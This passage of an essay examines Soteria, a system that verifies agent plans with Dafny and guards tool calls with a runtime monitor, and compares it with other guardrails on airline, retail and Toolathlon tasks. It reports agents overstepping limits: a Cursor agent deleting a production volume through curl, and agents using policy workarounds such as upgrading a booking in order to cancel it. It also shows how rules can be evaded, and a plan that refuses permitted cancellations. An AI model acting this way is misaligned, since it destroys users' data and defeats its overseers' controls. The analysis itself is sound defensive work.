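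The plan fails the policy compliance check. Dafny keeps a log of the relevant calls along each path and tests the formulas wherever the plan can end. At DONE, the log contains a cancellation but no No-Flown call, which breaks the rule. At NOT_PERMITTED, it contains no cancellation, so the rule holds. Soteria returns the broken rule to the language model, which gets up to eight retries. To pass, the plan must include the missing call and a guard that stops the plan unless the answer is true, because the formula requires a true answer.

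Dafny proves the result for any number of hours, whereas TLC would need an upper limit. But Dafny sometimes can't prove a true statement, and Soteria limits it to ten seconds per state, so Soteria may reject a correct plan.

All three checks miss another fault in this plan, which is that it refuses every cancellation request after 24 hours, even from business-class passengers, who can always cancel under the airline's policy. A refusal makes no cancellation call, so it can't break a rule about cancellations. A longer version of the plan in the paper's appendix has branches for business class and insurance.

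### A rule for deleting volumes

A team could write "delete a volume only after a confirmed backup of it" in the same form:

∀d : Delete-Volume. ∃b : Check-Backup. b ≺ d ∧ b.volume = d.volume ∧ b.status = "complete"

A plan that creates a backup and immediately deletes the volume breaks this rule because it never confirms that the backup finished. Suppose the agent adds that check, with one branch for "complete" and another for "failed". If the tool's contract also lists "pending" as a possible status, Dafny reports a dead end because neither branch covers it. If the contract mistakenly omits "pending", the plan passes and the agent can get stuck.

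The rule would also have accepted a disastrous deletion in April 2026. An agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a production volume belonging to PocketOS, whose software car rental businesses rely on. According to gu-log's *9 Seconds to Wipe Production* (2026), the cloud host Railway stored the volume's backups inside the volume, so they disappeared with it. The newest backup that PocketOS could still recover was three months old. To cover this case, the formula needs another condition:

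b.location ≠ d.volume

Even the improved rule would apply only to calls that Soteria recognises as volume deletions. The PocketOS agent sent its request with `curl`, a general command-line tool for web requests. Soteria would have logged that as a terminal command, so a formula about Delete-Volume would not have applied to it. The team would also have to deny the agent access to the terminal or to credentials that can delete volumes.

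Railway eventually recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that the dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, while a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway now applies the delay to both, which protects customers from a bad deletion whether or not anyone checked the plan.

### "Eventually" in a plan that ends

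Some of Soteria's rules require a later action. After writing a file, for example, the agent must read it back:

∀w : Write-File. ∃r : Read-File. w ≺ r ∧ r.path = w.path

The plan must eventually perform a read after the write. A monitor can't enforce this by blocking the write, because the read may still follow. For an agent that could run forever, this requirement is a liveness property. But a Soteria plan always ends, so Dafny can check, without a fairness assumption, whether the read has happened by the final state on every path, including paths where the plan gives up.

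According to the appendix, Soteria rejects any plan with a cycle, so plans can't contain endless loops. Plans can still repeat an action for each item in a list. The agent may also loop while carrying out a plan, because it can keep retrying a failed call if no rule forbids it. In the experiments, a limit of 100 steps per task stopped such retry loops.

Infrastructure plans often need to wait, for example until a new database has caught up with the old one. Because the plan can't contain cycles, an engineer could put the waiting inside one tool that returns "ready" or "timed out", but Dafny's proof would then depend on that tool terminating. The plan could also list three checks in a row and call a person if all of them fail. It can't keep retrying a copy until the copy succeeds, as Pistore and Vardi's strong cyclic plans can.

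At run time, the monitor checks these obligations only when the task ends. If the agent crashes between writing a configuration file and reading it back, the unverified file stays in place.

### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues used 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, in which a language model plays a customer talking to the agent. The other 43 came from Toolathlon and involve longer work with files, documents and the terminal. They compared Soteria with an unguarded agent and three kinds of guardrail:

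- NeMo Guardrails, which asks a language model whether each call follows the policy
- AgentSpec, which checks each call against formal rules
- Agent Behavioral Contracts, which checks conditions on the agent's state as it runs

All the agents received the written policy. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking a formal rule. The table compares Soteria with whichever alternative did best:

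| Language model | Airline: best alternative | Airline: Soteria | Retail: best alternative | Retail: Soteria | Toolathlon: best alternative | Toolathlon: Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

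Soteria's agents broke no rules in any of these tests, while at best 93% of the alternatives' runs were free of violations. But Soteria's monitor blocks calls using the same formulas that the researchers used to count violations, so zero violations is the expected result if the monitor works.

The success rates are more informative, though the gaps may overstate what Soteria adds. Unguarded Opus 4.6 completed 53.5% of the retail tasks, violations included, at a low reasoning setting. Anthropic reports 91.9% for the same language model on these tasks at its highest reasoning setting, without a plan verifier. Anthropic's test counted completed tasks and didn't apply Soteria's formulas, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a higher reasoning setting alone might produce much of the gain on retail.

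*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) found that seven of the 50 airline tasks depend on unclear parts of the policy, where graders accept only one of several defensible actions. The benchmark's next version revised 29 of the 50 tasks. Anthropic left the airline tasks out of its results for Opus 4.6 because of such loopholes.

Soteria's lead also shrank when He and colleagues repeated the airline test five times with GPT-5.4-mini and only three planning retries. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

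On Toolathlon, Opus with Soteria succeeded on eight of the 43 tasks without breaking any rules. Without Soteria, Opus completed 13 but broke at least one rule in eight of them. Which result is better depends on which rules are broken. Failing to read back a spreadsheet may be harmless, but deleting the wrong folder would not be.

These are the average costs per task with Opus:

| Tasks | Soteria | Alternatives |
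|---|---|---|
| Airline | $0.80 | $0.32 to $0.34 |
| Retail | $0.64 | $0.35 to $0.38 |
| Toolathlon | $0.43 | $0.90 to $0.98 |

In a conversation, Soteria makes a new plan each time the customer replies, which raises the cost. A Toolathlon task starts from a single request and needs only one plan, and that plan reduces wasted steps. Most infrastructure changes would probably resemble Toolathlon tasks in this respect. Median planning time was under three seconds per turn for every language model.

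### What brought the violations to zero

He and colleagues also built Soteria up one component at a time on the airline tasks. In this table, "completed" includes tasks in which the agent broke a rule:

| Setup | GPT-5.4-mini: completed | Violations | Gemini 3 Flash: completed | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 54% | 13 | 58% | 27 |
| With verification | 56% | 10 | 56% | 24 |
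| With verification and sub-plans | 54% | 12 | 62% | 22 |
| With the monitor too | 60% | 0 | 62% | 0 |

Verification removed only three violations for each language model, and the monitor removed the rest. The reduction from verification could be due to chance, since the unguarded agent's violation count had a standard deviation of 4.2 over the five repeated runs.

The proofs had little effect because the agent doesn't have to follow the plan. Soteria shows it a flowchart of the remaining steps, which gets shorter as results arrive, but the agent can still call any tool. With sub-plans, Dafny verified the plans for 65 of 68 planning turns, so most of the remaining violations probably came from agents that didn't follow a correct plan.

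Soteria also has a strict mode that allows only the calls the plan permits in its current state, much like the program counter proposed for TraceFix. In this mode, an agent cancelling one of a customer's reservations couldn't look up another, although the lookup is harmless. The experiments used the flowchart instead of strict mode.

The ablation doesn't include the monitor without a plan, so it can't show how much the plan adds to a good monitor. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of what a monitor can do alone. Its system, Agent-C, uses no verified plan. It checks a tool call before it runs and makes the language model choose again if the call would break a rule. Agent-C also eliminated violations on retail and airline tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark. The share of tasks completed within the rules rose from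 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. The Soteria paper cites Agent-C but doesn't compare the two systems. Nguyen's *VerAct* likewise reports no violations in 28,080 runs of a system that checks each proposed action with symbolic rules.

### What the plan still contributes

A plan can help an agent finish its task. In the retail tasks that required a change to an order, unguarded Opus made the expected kind of change only 57% of the time. In one case it looked up the customer, the order and the products over 11 calls, then handed the customer to a human instead of making the exchange. With Soteria, Opus always made the expected kind of change. This benefit may come from the plan rather than from verifying it, since adding verification in the ablation raised GPT-5.4-mini's completion rate by only two percentage points and lowered Gemini's by two.

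The stronger argument for proving a plan in advance is that a monitor may intervene too late. Suppose an agent stops a shop's database and starts to move it, but the monitor blocks the next step because it would break a rule. This prevents the violation but leaves the shop offline. Dafny could have rejected the plan before the agent stopped the database. Airline bookings rarely get stuck halfway like this, so these experiments may understate the value of verification for infrastructure. A plan can also include required follow-up steps, such as reading a file back.

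Sub-plans make the proofs easier. Each one covers a standard procedure, such as cancelling a reservation, and Dafny verifies it before the agent uses it. A larger plan can then call it like a tool, relying on its contract and handling both success and refusal. With GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks, sub-plans had these effects:

| | Without sub-plans | With sub-plans |
|---|---|---|
| Median plan size | 11 states | 8 states |
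| Verified at the first attempt | 23.3% | 48.5% |
| Verified within the retry limit | 38 of 60 (63.3%) | 65 of 68 (95.6%) |

Without verified sub-plans, the language model often kept breaking the same policy rules, because fixing the violations meant redesigning the plan. When it had them, most of the remaining failures were syntax errors. An infrastructure team could write a verified sub-plan for "back up a volume, confirm the backup and delete the volume". These steps belong in one sub-plan because Dafny checks each sub-plan separately. A sub-plan that only deletes the volume would fail the backup rule, even if an earlier one had made the backup.

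### Rules that needed correcting

The airline tasks needed 24 formulas, the shop tasks 33 and Toolathlon 41, and each set took a few hours to write. The first versions had been reviewed clause by clause, but while auditing the results, He and colleagues still corrected formulas that misstated the policy and added some that were missing. An infrastructure team should therefore expect mistakes in its own formulas. It needs to find them before an agent deletes anything, for example by planting bugs in plans and checking that the formulas reject them.

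Some of the published formulas still look looser than the airline's policy as *τ-bench* (2024), the original benchmark, states it:

| Policy | Formula | What the formula allows |
|---|---|---|
| An insured economy passenger can cancel only if the insurance condition is met | The passenger has insurance | An insured passenger cancels after a change of mind |
| Compensation is $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one | The amount is $100 or $50 per passenger | Three passengers on a delayed flight get $300 instead of $150 |

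The longer cancellation plan in Soteria's appendix accepts insurance only if the reason is health or weather. The formula doesn't require this condition, so a plan without it would also pass.

An agent can also obey every formula but defeat the policy's purpose. In one run, an unguarded agent upgraded a reservation to business class so that it could cancel it. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. As printed, though, their formulas would allow it if the agent made the No-Flown check and looked up the reservation again after the upgrade. Claude Opus 4.5 found a similar way to change flights that the policy said it couldn't change. Anthropic stopped this by stating the policy's intent more explicitly, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*. Dafny can't use a stated intention, so someone has to add a formula that blocks the workaround. In infrastructure,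 an agent might similarly relabel a production volume as a test volume and then delete it.

### From bookings to infrastructure

Soteria's formulas cover only the agent's own tool calls. If a customer places an order after the agent confirms a backup, or another agent deletes the backup, the log doesn't change and the proof still holds. An engineer using TLA+ can add steps for customers and other agents. In Soteria, the nearest substitute is a rule requiring the agent to stop new writes before making the backup, but another agent could still turn writes back on.

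The proofs also assume the tool contracts are true. If a result contradicts a contract, Soteria aborts the task because the proof is no longer reliable. Aborting may be right for a strange booking record, but aborting a half-finished migration could leave a service offline. Soteria also goes ahead with a partly verified plan when it runs out of retries. The monitor still applies, but an infrastructure team should have it stop and call a person instead.

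The Toolathlon rules include several for infrastructure, although the 43 tasks came from work with files, documents and the terminal, not Kubernetes. As printed, these rules leave large gaps:

| Rule | What it would still allow |
|---|---|
| Look up pods, deployments or services before deleting a Kubernetes resource | Looking up one service and deleting another |
| Delete nothing in a namespace (a named section of a cluster) with "prod" in its name | Deleting the production database in a namespace called "live" |
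| Keep the number of replicas between 0 and 500 | Scaling a service to 0, which shuts it down |
| Run no terminal command containing `rm -rf` or three similar strings | Running `terraform destroy` |

Another rule blocks terminal commands that contain both "rm" and a common document extension, such as ".csv". Because "terraform" contains "rm", the monitor would stop an agent from saving a harmless list with `terraform output > servers.csv`.

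Protection built into the tools can make up for some unclear rules. Cao found ambiguities in both the shop's and the airline's policies, but the shop's tools rejected the disputed actions, so the ambiguities in its policy affected no retail tasks. The airline's tools left more decisions to the agent. AWS's deletion protection works like the shop's tools, as long as the agent can't turn it off.
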